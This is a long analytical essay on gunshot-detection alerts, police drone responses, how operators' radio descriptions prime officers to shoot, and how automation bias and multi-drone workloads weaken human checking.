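Reviewers change the computer's classification nearly 10% of the time, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Employees Not Only Have The Power To Alter Gunshot Reports*, so they do not approve everything. But that rate could result from careful people checking a good classifier or careless people checking a bad one, and the only way to know which is to count the computer's actual errors.

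Audits have instead counted what police found at the scene. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of a Gun-Related Crime* (2021) covered 50,176 alerts over 17 months, all of which reviewers had judged to be probable gunfire. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with any recorded outcome. Only 2.1% of the alerts shared an event number with a documented stop of a person, although a keyword search found 1,366 more stops that may have been connected.

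New York's figures are slightly higher. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that police confirmed a shooting after between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months sampled from 2022 and 2023. In the audit's breakdown of the 940 alerts from June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be something else, such as firecrackers, and could not tell whether the other 771 were shootings.

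These figures are hard to interpret because so many alerts were neither confirmed nor ruled out. Someone can fire a gun, pick up the casings and leave before police arrive, so the true share of false alerts in New York that month could be anywhere from 5% to 87%. The police department objected that the measure does not track shootings confirmed after the first investigation. Chicago's deputy inspector general said her office had studied operational value, not accuracy. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking agreed that better outcome data would be valuable and wanted more attention to the alerts that lead police to evidence or a victim. Even on the most favourable reading, though, an officer or operator who responds to an alert will usually find nothing that confirms it.

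The way New York's police measured the system's performance gave SoundThinking little reason to reduce false alerts. The contract set a target of 90% for this ratio:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts count among the alerts sent, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. Had it also sent 165 false alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 90% (270 out of 300) and met the target. Nothing in the audit suggests that the company did this. But a reviewer who is unsure about a sound has a reason to send an alert, because the company loses money only for missed shootings.

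Newer evidence has not settled the matter. Buchanan (2026) reported in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that the Phoenix city council voted on 2 December 2026 to keep a rival system, FireFLY, for five more years. Buchanan cites two reviews from 2026. One found no consistent reduction in crime, and the other found no evidence that the technology improves public safety, but most of the research they cover concerns other systems. Phoenix police say that FireFLY cut response times in the areas it covers from 18 minutes to 12.

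### How a good detector sends most drones to nothing

Even a good detector can have a low confirmation rate. Suppose a city's sensors pick up 10,000 loud bangs a month, and 100 of them are gunshots. The detector catches 95% of the gunshots and wrongly flags 5% of the other bangs. A reviewer then rejects 80% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones.

| Stage | Gunshots | Other bangs | Share that are gunshots |
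|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors pick up | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Detector flags | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Reviewer passes on | 90 | 99 | 48% |

If every flag launched a drone, 495 of 590 flights, or about five in six, would go to a firework, a backfiring engine or a nail gun. If the reviewer checks each flag first, slightly more than half of flights still would.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of bangs that are gunshots, *s* is the share of gunshots that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other bangs that it wrongly flags. When *p* is small, *f* matters far more than *s*. Catching every gunshot would raise the share of real alerts only from 16% to 17%, but cutting *f* from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. On a night full of fireworks, *p* falls and so does the share of real alerts, even though *s* and *f* stay the same.

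Real reviewers are probably less accurate than the one in this example, because they hear the same recording that the computer got wrong and are more likely to make the same mistake. If the reviewer rejected only 20% of the false alerts, about 19% of the remaining alerts would be real, hardly better than with no reviewer. A drone operator can see the street, which the reviewer cannot.

### Two alerts about guns in schools

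Alerts from software that searches school camera feeds for guns are even less likely to be correct. Most schools go for years without a gun in front of a camera, so nearly every alert will be false, and a great deal depends on the people who check it. Two cases from late 2025, neither involving a drone, show different ways this can go wrong.

In October 2025, a system made by Omnilert flagged a possible gun outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, where a teenager was holding a crisp packet. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the boy before they established that he was unarmed.

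In December 2025, a system made by ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. The company's staff, who review each detection, passed the image on as a possible gun. The school locked down and police came to look for an armed intruder.

In Florida, the human reviewer made the same mistake as the software. A longer look, a second camera angle or a reviewer less afraid of missing a real gun might have helped. None of these would have made a difference in Baltimore County, where the reviewers correctly cancelled the alert. They lacked working means, one of the five conditions for meaningful oversight. Their cancellation changed the alert's status in the system but not what the principal and the police did next, because it did not reach them.

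ShotSpotter avoids the Baltimore County problem at its first check, because police get no alert until a reviewer has approved the sound. The problem returns at the second check, when a drone operator looks at the scene. In Omaha, the alert goes to commanders, dispatchers, the real-time crime centre and patrol officers at the same time. If the operator sees only teenagers with firecrackers, he or she has to correct an alert that everyone else received more than a minute earlier.

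### When an automatic launch is worth it

The case for launching automatically is that an unnecessary flight does little harm and someone can recall the drone, while a delay may lead to a death. Gunfire also often goes unreported, which leaves no emergency call for anyone to assess. In Pueblo, police received 911 calls for only 608 of 3,383 ShotSpotter alerts over two years. SoundThinking takes this as evidence of unreported gunfire, though some of the other 2,775 alerts may have been false alarms. Over the same period, alerts led responders to 37 victims who needed first aid, or about one for every 91 alerts. If a drone found even a few such people a minute sooner, a department might reasonably accept dozens of empty flights for each.

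A drone can also check an alert with less danger to bystanders than armed officers who expect a gunman. New York's officers spent an estimated 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they never confirmed. A drone would not save all that time, since an empty street seen from above doesn't prove that nobody fired. But it can sometimes find evidence quickly. On the first flight after Pueblo connected its detectors to its drones, the thermal camera located the shell casings, although the shooters had gone.

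Removing the operator's decision saves less time than it may seem. In Omaha it would save about 20 seconds, while the acoustic review before it takes up to 60. A department could recover most of both by launching as soon as the computer flags a sound and having the reviewer work while the drone flies. On a 90-second flight, even a 60-second review would finish 30 seconds before the drone arrived. The drone should turn back unless the reviewer confirms the sound, so that a slow review delays its arrival rather than needlessly putting a camera over someone's garden. Miami Beach already overlaps the launch and the check for number plates, though Diaz did not mention any automatic return. This approach would require more take-offs, 590 a month instead of 189 in the example above, and about 400 of them would end early. It would not work with the DefendEye system's ten-second flight, because the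 drone would arrive long before the reviewer had finished.

Someone must also be free to recall the drone. In Omaha, federal permission allows one operator to fly up to four drones. An operator following a suspect with one drone may not notice that another has launched in response to a firework. A drone responding to a false alert is also unavailable for other calls. If each of the 495 false flights lasted 14 minutes, the average flight time in Schenectady, they would keep one drone busy for about 16% of the month.

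How much a flight intrudes on privacy depends on what the camera records on the way. Flock told Axios that its drones point their cameras at the horizon until they reach the target (*Fulton sheriff's office deploys drone to patrol for contraband*, 2026). A drone recalled before then records little of anyone's home. A drone that arrives and looks around for a few minutes can record people who had nothing to do with the alert. EFF points to leaked footage from San Francisco in which police drones watched innocent people for minutes without their noticing. EFF has also reported that some drones can read number plates, so a search for a gunman may log every car on the street.

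These burdens fall repeatedly on the same people. New York put its first sensors in the precincts with the most confirmed shootings, which makes sense for detecting gunfire, but residents there would also get nearly all the wasted flights. In the example above, automatic launches would send about 16 drones a day over the neighbourhoods with sensors for nothing. One such flight is a small intrusion, but 16 a day are close to a standing patrol, and a city council should have to approve them as one.

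Recalling a drone doesn't cancel the alert that triggered its launch. Officers who have heard "shots fired" may keep driving, and they arrive expecting a gun. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers had cited how often alerts occurred in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down people there. So an unnecessary flight does little harm only if officers don't set off too. Holding them back until the drone operator has checked the scene would avoid this problem, but it would delay help when an alert is real. Dispatchers could instead send officers at once and tell them that sensors have picked up a sound like gunfire but nobody has seen a gun yet.

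## Describing the scene to officers on the way

Until a drone arrives, officers driving to a call know only what a caller or a sensor has reported. Once it arrives, its operator can watch the scene and describe it to them. The operator may correct a false report of a gun, but may also report a gun that isn't there.

The operator interprets the picture and reduces it to a few words on the radio. Officers form an expectation from those words, which then affects how they interpret the person's movements when they meet him.

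Officers can come to treat an operator's guess as fact. Suppose the picture shows a man with a dark object about as long as his hand. The operator, who has heard the caller mention a gun, thinks the object is probably a gun and tells officers that the man appears to be holding one. An officer listening over a siren catches only the word "gun". When the man raises his hand, the officer sees a gun coming up. The officer is now much more certain than the picture justified, even though nobody lied. The caller's report has also counted twice, because officers heard it directly and then heard from an operator who had been influenced by it.

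### What a drone camera can identify

Whether an operator can tell a phone from a pistol depends partly on how much of the picture the object fills. BRINC's Responder, one of the drones that CJTTEC describes, has a full-HD camera with a 60-degree field of view and a total zoom of 42 times. If it hovers 200 feet up and 200 feet to one side of a man, it is about 86 metres from him. Without zoom, the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers about 100 metres (2 × 86 × tan 30°), so each pixel covers about 5 centimetres and a 15-centimetre phone is about three pixels long. At ten times zoom, the phone is about 29 pixels long, enough to show an outline but perhaps not to identify the object. At full zoom it is about 120 pixels long, though part of that zoom is probably digital, which enlarges the picture without adding detail.

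A drone's height also affects how large an object appears on camera. Police in Miami Beach fly drones no higher than 150 feet, while those in Asheville, North Carolina, may fly them at 400 feet downtown. From the same horizontal distance and at ten times zoom, the phone would be 33 pixels long in Miami Beach and 18 in Asheville.

At 42 times zoom, the picture is only about 2.4 metres wide, so an operator studying the man's hand would not see a second person three metres away. Many police drones carry a separate wide-angle camera, but one person can't study both pictures at once.

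Even with a sharp camera, a bad angle can hide what a person is holding. From directly overhead, a man's head and shoulders hide hands that he holds close to his body. A lower angle shows more of his hands, but trees, roofs and parked cars get in the way. A pistol pointed at the camera shows little except its muzzle, and a phone seen edge-on is a thin dark bar. If there is time, the operator can fly around for a better view.

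Live video also loses detail and arrives late. Software compresses it for transmission, and fast movement loses the most detail, so the picture may be least clear when someone pulls a hand out of a pocket. Interference from a city's wireless networks can also degrade the drone's link. With a one-second delay, the operator may see the hand start to move after the movement has finished.

In the dark, an ordinary camera needs longer exposures, which blur anything that moves. A thermal camera makes a person easy to find, but it shows temperature, not colour or markings, so a phone and a pistol may both look like a cool patch against a warm hand. It also has far fewer pixels, and the thermal sensor often paired with DJI's Matrice 350 produces an image only 640 pixels wide. If that sensor had the same 60-degree view as the Responder's camera, a phone 86 metres away would fill about one pixel. No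 camera on these drones can show a gun inside a pocket.

Operators can make up for some of this by waiting for the person to use the object, as they did with the lighter in Chula Vista and the phone in Montgomery County. This will often reveal more than zooming in on it.

### How one sentence changes whether officers shoot

The best evidence on how a description affects officers comes from Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers. Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, recruited them from 18 agencies in two states. They averaged 11 years on the job, according to Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

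Each officer stood alone in front of a blank simulator screen with a laser training pistol and heard a recorded dispatch call. It described a possible trespass by an unfamiliar white man walking around a house and peering in at the windows. About 100 officers heard nothing more. Half of the rest heard an update on the way that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

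The screen then showed a man who matched the description, facing the officer with his hands in his jacket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed something at the officer. Each officer saw one of two versions of the video, in which the object was either a phone, as if he wanted to film, or a handgun.

| Update on the way | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
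|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 17% to 42% with no update, 48% to 74% after the gun message and 2% to 16% after the phone message. These intervals do not overlap, so the differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to chance.

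Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In the university's release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he rejects the idea that officers simply put their own safety first whenever they are unsure. The 6% figure supports him, since most officers who expected a phone did not shoot despite a sudden movement towards them.

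However, an operator who reports a gun as a phone can endanger officers. All the officers who saw the gun fired their own weapons, but Taylor noticed that those who had expected a phone fired much later. He reported the delay as an observation, not a measured result.

Both updates used the words "appears to be", yet 62% of officers who heard that the man appeared to have a gun shot him when he was holding a phone. Adding the phrase evidently does little to protect an unarmed person, though it may make the operator feel suitably cautious.

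Taylor's result comes from one experiment. The nearest comparison is an earlier, much simpler experiment, reported in 2018 by Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*. They showed 51 officers and 102 students photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object, and gave them 650 milliseconds to press a button marked "shoot" or "don't shoot". On half the trials, participants first received a message that the suspect was armed. The message was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it could be wrong. They made errors on 20.2% of trials when the message was wrong, compared with 14.7% when an unarmed man appeared without any message about a weapon.

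That difference of 5.5 percentage points is much smaller than the 34 points in Taylor's experiment. Every photograph showed the object in plain view, so participants could correct a false message by looking, whereas Taylor's officers saw a hand come out of a pocket. The warning that messages might be wrong may also have helped. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered, but both suggest that a false message does harm even among people trained to check for themselves.

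Johnson and colleagues also model how a message might affect an officer's decision to shoot. In their model, a person starts somewhere between two thresholds, one for shooting and one for not shooting, and collects noisy evidence until reaching one of them. A report of a gun could move the starting point closer to the threshold for shooting. It could also change how the person reads the evidence, so that reaching for a wallet looks like reaching for a weapon. If only the starting point moves, an officer who stays behind cover and keeps watching can gather enough evidence to overcome it. More watching will help less if the report changes how the officer reads the evidence, and the officer will then need somebody to correct the report.

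### What carries over to drone operators

Taylor tested messages from dispatchers, not drone operators. The two situations are very similar, since officers in both hear a short statement from a colleague they trust before they see the person. But officers may give more weight to an operator who is watching the man than to a dispatcher repeating a caller. They may also have the drone's video on their phones, and the operator can keep updating the description. The simulator left out much of what officers do on a real street, such as backing away or consulting a partner, so its percentages do not predict how often real officers would shoot.

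Taylor's results allow a rough calculation of how accurate an operator has to be. Suppose an operator always names the object and mistakes a share *q* of phones for guns. If officers react as Taylor's did, the percentage who shoot a man with a phone is 62*q* + 6(1 − *q*). This equals the 28% who shot after no update when *q* is about 0.39. By this measure, an operator who mistook fewer than 39% of phones for guns would do better than one who stayed silent.

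But this assumes that nobody has mentioned a gun yet. On a weapons call the caller already has, so officers start closer to the 62% condition. An operator who wrongly confirms the caller's report may add little to the danger, while one who corrects it could remove most of that danger. Correcting the caller is the most valuable thing an operator can do on such a call, but its effect on officers is inferred, because none of the groups in Taylor's experiment heard a report of a gun followed by a correction.

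### Five encounters

The taco shop call in Chula Vista is the clearest success. The man twirled what was thought to be a gun and at times pointed it at himself, according to Government Technology, but the drone operator told officers it was not a gun before they met him. No one knows what they would have done without that information.

In Los Angeles in July 2022, an officer on the ground correctly recognised that a man was not holding a gun. Two callers had reported a man with a gun, and two officers were following Jermaine Petit, a 39-year-old Air Force veteran, along a pavement. One officer saw Petit take out a black metal object and thought it was a gun, then looked again and said, "That's not a gun bro." The Los Angeles Police Department's *Officer-Involved Shooting, FID No. 037-22* (2023) records that the officer later denied speaking to his partner. The partner, Daryl Glover, heard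 him and asked whether he was sure, partly to make him consider that it might be a gun.

A sergeant then drove up alongside Petit. The department's report does not mention anyone telling the sergeant about the doubt. An officer shouted at Petit to drop the object, which turned out to be part of a car door lock. About three seconds later, the sergeant fired twice from his car. Glover thought the shots were a gunfight and fired once. All three shots came within 1.41 seconds, according to *Non-Fatal Officer Involved Shooting of Jermaine Petit* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2024). Petit survived with wounds to his jaw and shoulder.

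The dispatcher had first described a "black semiautomatic handgun". A later broadcast about the second call said it was unknown whether the man had one. The sergeant told investigators that he had seen a small, dark semi-automatic. This is what we would expect from Taylor's experiment, but the object was black and roughly gun-shaped, so he might have made the same mistake without the dispatcher's description.

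Reviewers reached different conclusions, partly because they applied different tests. The police chief found that the sergeant's shots broke department policy but Glover's did not, and he faulted all three officers' tactics. The department's review board wanted the officer who recognised the object to make sure his partner had understood. The city's Police Commission voted 3–0 to uphold the finding against the sergeant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer faulted in 2022 shooting of unarmed man* (2023). The district attorney found both men's use of force reasonable. In late February 2026, a federal jury found that deadly force had not been necessary and awarded Petit's daughter $3 million, as the Daily Journal's *Jury awards $3M in LAPD shooting of Air Force veteran* (2026) reported. Petit had died in 2024 of an undetermined cause, according to MyNewsLA.

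None of these accounts mentions a drone. The case is relevant because a correct identification failed to convince an officer within earshot, and apparently never reached the sergeant. A drone operator could have used a radio channel that all three officers could hear. But the operator would have been contradicting two callers from a distance, and would have had to finish the correction before the sergeant drew level with Petit.

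In Aurora, Colorado, in September 2025, staff watching a drone's video gave officers an accurate but incomplete description. Blaze Balle-Mason, 17, had called 911 from a petrol station and said that he had a loaded pistol in his sweatshirt and was waiting to shoot police. Staff at the city's Real Time Information Center, who were watching him through the drone and a fixed camera, told officers that his right hand was under his sweatshirt and that he appeared to be concealing something. They could not see what it was, according to the 18th Judicial District Attorney's Office's *Report of Findings regarding the Officer-Involved Shooting on September 18, 2025* (2026).

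When officers ordered him to show his hands, he walked towards them. An officer hit him with four less-lethal rounds. He then ran at them with his hand still hidden, and the same officer shot him dead. He had no gun, as CBS News reported. The district attorney declined to bring charges.

The staff saw that Balle-Mason had a hand hidden in his pocket and inferred that he was holding something. The 18th Judicial District Attorney's Office correctly describes their report as consistent with his claim to have a pistol. But someone pretending to have a gun would also keep a hand in his pocket, so the report was almost no help in judging whether the gun existed. Officers who heard it could reasonably have taken it as confirmation. It probably changed little, because his threats and his charge at the officers would have alarmed them anyway. The four officers met beside the building to plan their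 approach, which might have been a good moment to look at the live video. The prosecutor does not say whether they could.

In Denver in April 2026, a doubt about the weapon did reach police. A relative had called 911 about Joseph Martinez, 58, who was in a back garden with what looked like a hunting rifle but was a BB gun. Officers spent more than an hour ordering him to drop it while a drone filmed, according to Denver7. One officer fired five rounds after Martinez allegedly pointed the gun at him, and Martinez died in hospital.

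In CBS News' *Denver police release details in deadly shooting of man with BB gun*, a police commander said someone had relayed that the weapon might not be real or functioning, "but there was no more information". He did not say who sent the message or what it was based on. It may have come from the drone operator, the family or a nearby officer. It is also unclear whether the officer who fired had heard it. When police released the footage, investigators had not yet determined whether the shooting was justified.

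A BB rifle can look like a real one even up close, so more time and a better camera might not have helped in Denver. But the relative who called might have known what Martinez owned. Somebody at the drone desk or in dispatch could have phoned the relative to ask, as operators in Chula Vista do with callers, and then told officers the answer and its source.

The San Francisco case shows a drone can also change the scene it is filming. In March 2025, a woman reported that a neighbour, Dmitri Hochstatter, had shouted at her children while holding a gun. Police flew drones over his garden, and an officer phoned his wife, who said he was depressed and had been drinking. Hochstatter pointed his pistol at a drone, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *OIS Town Hall Remarks* (2025). He then moved along the fence, waving the pistol. An officer on a neighbour's deck fired, and Hochstatter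 survived.

Seconds earlier, that officer had said he could see "only his right hand", according to Mission Local. The drone had a better view. From the deck, a man aiming at a drone could look like a man aiming at neighbours or police, and the operator was well placed to explain the difference or move the drone away. Police have not published what the operator said. They had asked for a loudspeaker to talk to Hochstatter, but it had not arrived by the time the officer fired, an hour after the 911 call. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the drones had loudspeakers.

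Hochstatter's lawyer told Mission Local (2025) that the unmarked drones had confused his client, who "had no idea" that police were watching. The lawyer also denied that Hochstatter had fired, although prosecutors charged him with doing so. Police found five casings from the officer's rifle but, by a public meeting ten days later, none from Hochstatter's pistol. KTVU's *SFPD hold virtual town-hall on police shooting that used drone assistance* reported that the police chief said at the meeting that he could not yet give a conclusive answer.

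### What the operator should say

These cases and Taylor's results suggest four practices: reporting what is visible before what it might mean, saying how certain the identification is, repeating a correction until officers acknowledge it, and having one person fly while another talks on the radio. No experiment with drone operators and responding officers appears to support any of these directly. Taylor's results make the first three plausible because they show how much a single sentence can matter, but he compared a report of a gun with a report of a phone and didn't test whether careful descriptions work better than careless ones.

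Applied to the encounters above, the first three practices might have produced wording like this:

| What someone said | A more careful version |
|---|---|
| Aurora: he appears to be concealing something | "His right hand is in his front pocket. I cannot see a weapon." |
| Los Angeles: "That's not a gun bro" | "Correction for all units. I can see the object clearly and it is not a gun. Sergeant, acknowledge." |
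| San Francisco, after the shooting: he "just shot himself in the arm" | "Shots fired. His right arm is bleeding. I did not see who fired." |

Putting observation before inference lets officers judge the inference for themselves. It also separates what the operator has seen from what others have reported, as in "The caller says he has a gun, and I have not seen one." But this takes longer to say. If an operator can clearly see a pistol, the first word should be "gun", because an officer could be killed while the operator carefully describes its shape and colour.

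Operators need to say more than "appears to be" to convey how certain they are, since that phrase did not stop most of Taylor's officers from shooting. Giving the reason for the doubt may work better, such as that the operator saw the object for two seconds from behind. The Denver message apparently conveyed doubt without a reason, so officers had little basis for acting on it. Operators should also be especially careful before saying that an object is harmless, because Taylor's officers seemed to react late to a gun when they expected a phone.

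A correction has to replace something officers already believe, so one quiet transmission may not be enough. The operator should address the officers closest to the person by name or call sign and ask each to confirm. If the channel is busy, the operator needs a way to clear it. San Francisco police use the radio code Code 33 to clear the channel in an emergency, and a department could let operators use such a code to withdraw a report of a weapon. In the last second or two before a confrontation, a correction could distract an officer facing a real threat. Nobody seems to have measured when that risk outweighs the benefit, which is a good reason to send corrections early.

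Miami Beach assigns flying and radio work to different people, so the person on the radio can watch the man's hands and listen for acknowledgements without also having to avoid a building. The second person may also disagree with the first, but this helps only if both look at the picture before either says what it shows. If the pilot announces a gun, a colleague is likely to see one too, for the same reason that Taylor's officers did. The description can also change as it passes from one person to the other, so the person on the radio needs to see the live picture and not just repeat what the pilot says.

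Taylor's method could test most of this with a few more groups of officers. One group could hear that a man is holding a dark object that the operator cannot identify. Another could hear a report of a gun, then a correction that is either given once or repeated until the officer acknowledges it. If officers who heard the correction shot the man with the phone about 6% of the time, departments could rely on corrections. If the figure stayed near 62%, operators would have to get the first description right, and supervisors would need to hold officers back until the operators had done so.

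## How automation and workload weaken an operator's checking

An operator can correct a false report of a gun only if they keep checking the drone's video. Software can weaken this checking in two ways. It may suggest a classification, such as by drawing a box labelled "weapon" around an object, and the operator may accept it without looking closely. It can also do so much of the flying that the department assigns each operator more drones. The operator may then be watching another screen when the man reported to have a gun lights a cigarette, and miss a sign that the report was wrong.

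### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong prompt. For example, the software labels a phone as a gun, and the operator reports a gun. In an omission error, the operator misses something because no prompt drew attention to it. The software might mark the man the caller described but not a second man behind a parked car, so the operator doesn't report the second man.

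Complacency is related to automation bias, but the term describes how little a person monitors a machine, whether or not anything goes wrong. An operator who stops checking a drone because it has always flown itself home safely is complacent even if it does so again. Automation bias can also occur without complacency. An operator may study the video closely, see something that looks like a phone, and still report a gun because the software did, so telling that operator to look more often would not help.

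### The founding experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in 1999. Students steered a simulated aircraft, watched gauges and responded to events. Some worked unaided, while others had a computer that monitored the gauges, announced events and recommended responses. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right.

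When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it on the same events. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although their gauges contradicted it.

For drone operators, the missed events are probably the more worrying result. The students missed things they would almost certainly have caught without the computer, because they had stopped looking for them, even though it gave them no false information. However, the students had nothing at stake. The figures also cover only the events on which the computer failed, so they don't show whether it did more harm than good.

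A 1993 experiment on complacency by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people can miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People whose only job was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

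Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with monitoring, and that practice alone does not remove it. Automation bias affected both novices and experts, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. They traced both problems largely to attention. If they are right, a department can't rely on experienced police officers as operators, or on a second person looking at the same software label, to prevent these problems.

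### Newer experiments with AI

Recent studies have found similar errors in people who check the output of modern AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors to receive either correct AI advice on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI and had about 12 minutes per case.

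The effort of rejecting an AI's answer also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. When people had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. Rejecting a "weapon" label at a drone desk should therefore take one click, and any explanation should wait until after the flight.

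*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a larger study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a task closer to the operator's. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to new software might therefore leave operators at the stage where they are most likely to over-rely on it. However, the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of a course.

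Asking people to check everything doesn't work well either. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues did not measure which approach caught more errors. To focus on a drone software's weaknesses, an operator would need to know, for instance, whether it often mistakes dark phones for guns at dusk. Departments can tell operators this only if someone has collected the software's mistakes.

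None of these studies used live drone video. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how often police drone operators follow a wrong label or miss an unlabelled danger, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

### Time pressure and when to follow the machine

Some studies suggest that people rely more on a machine when they are short of time. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to predict students' exam performance with help from an AI. People with more time rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions. The researchers suggested giving people extra time on the cases where the AI is least confident.

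But the effect is not universal. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used the different forms, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI behaved differently from those who did not. This makes sense because advice takes time to use. Haste will probably increase an operator's reliance on a coloured box on the video, which they can take in at once, but a hurried operator may ignore a paragraph of explanation that takes several seconds to read.

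Relying on the machine under pressure can also be the right choice. Suppose software tells phones from guns correctly 90% of the time, while an operator gets 95% right after looking for 20 seconds but only 75% after two. The operator would do better to follow the software when they have two seconds, but not when they have 20. Sterz and colleagues point out that people also override machines that are right.

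However, the operator is there to check the software, and cannot do so by following it. In the same example, suppose the operator takes the two-second look before seeing the label, and that the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's. They will agree 70% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the operator can tell officers that the object is unidentified. So even a poor look is valuable if it is independent. An operator who sees the label first and adopts it will always agree with the software, and their shared answer will be right only 90% of the time.

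As with gunshot alerts, the result also depends on how common guns are. If only one object in 20 is a gun, the software's "gun" label is right 32% of the time on its own and 59% of the time when the operator agrees. When both label an object a phone, they are right more than 99% of the time. The combination would be much better at dismissing false reports of guns than at confirming true ones. The figures would be less favourable in practice, because the operator and the software will often be wrong about the same pictures.

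The software could also show the operator how uncertain its identification is. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that give a set of possible answers, chosen so that the correct one is in the set with at least a stated probability. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than those without one. The label "phone or handgun" would give a drone operator a reason to zoom in, when they might pick up the radio if it read only "handgun". A drone system should not, however, act on a single answer without a person's judgement.

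### One operator for several drones

An operator who distrusts every label still can't check one drone's picture while looking at another's. Part 107 of the FAA's rules normally limits a pilot to one drone at a time. The FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* allow exceptions for uses such as light shows and large-scale mapping, and police departments are now obtaining exceptions too.

Skydio has pushed hardest for letting one pilot operate several drones. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) sets out the company's aim of having one pilot operate up to four, so that departments can expand without hiring in proportion. Las Vegas police received the first such approval in September 2025. Twelve more public safety agencies followed in March 2026, including the police in New York, San Francisco, Omaha and Brookhaven. DroneXL (2026) noted that nobody had published the waivers'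 conditions with the announcement. *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in August Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, was still arguing for growth without an extra operator for every drone.

Police departments have limited staff, but that alone does not require one operator to fly several drones at once. Las Vegas police logged more than 10,000 flights in 2025, according to DroneXL. If each lasted 14 minutes, the average in Schenectady, then an average of about 0.27 drones were in the air at a time. One operator could cover many launch sites by flying one drone at a time, as long as calls did not overlap. A department would need the new permission to fly several at once mainly when calls overlapped, which is when it is busiest.

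An FAA official told Autonomy Global that federal reviewers typically limit each operator to about four drones, depending on the automation, human factors and the complexity of the mission. Applicants must show that going from one drone to three does not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that communication and awareness hold up as the workload rises. Skydio calls the process streamlined, which may mean that the FAA has standardised the application but still judges each system on its merits.

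The number of drones that regulators let one pilot supervise varies widely with the task. In May 2026, Sunflower Labs, a maker of private security drones, announced a waiver for one pilot to supervise six. In July, the FAA allowed one pilot to operate up to 20 Skydio drones. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) requires preplanned routes within the boundaries of the site or right of way, and it prohibits hovering over people who are not part of the operation. Most DFR flights, by contrast, follow unplanned routes and hover over such people.

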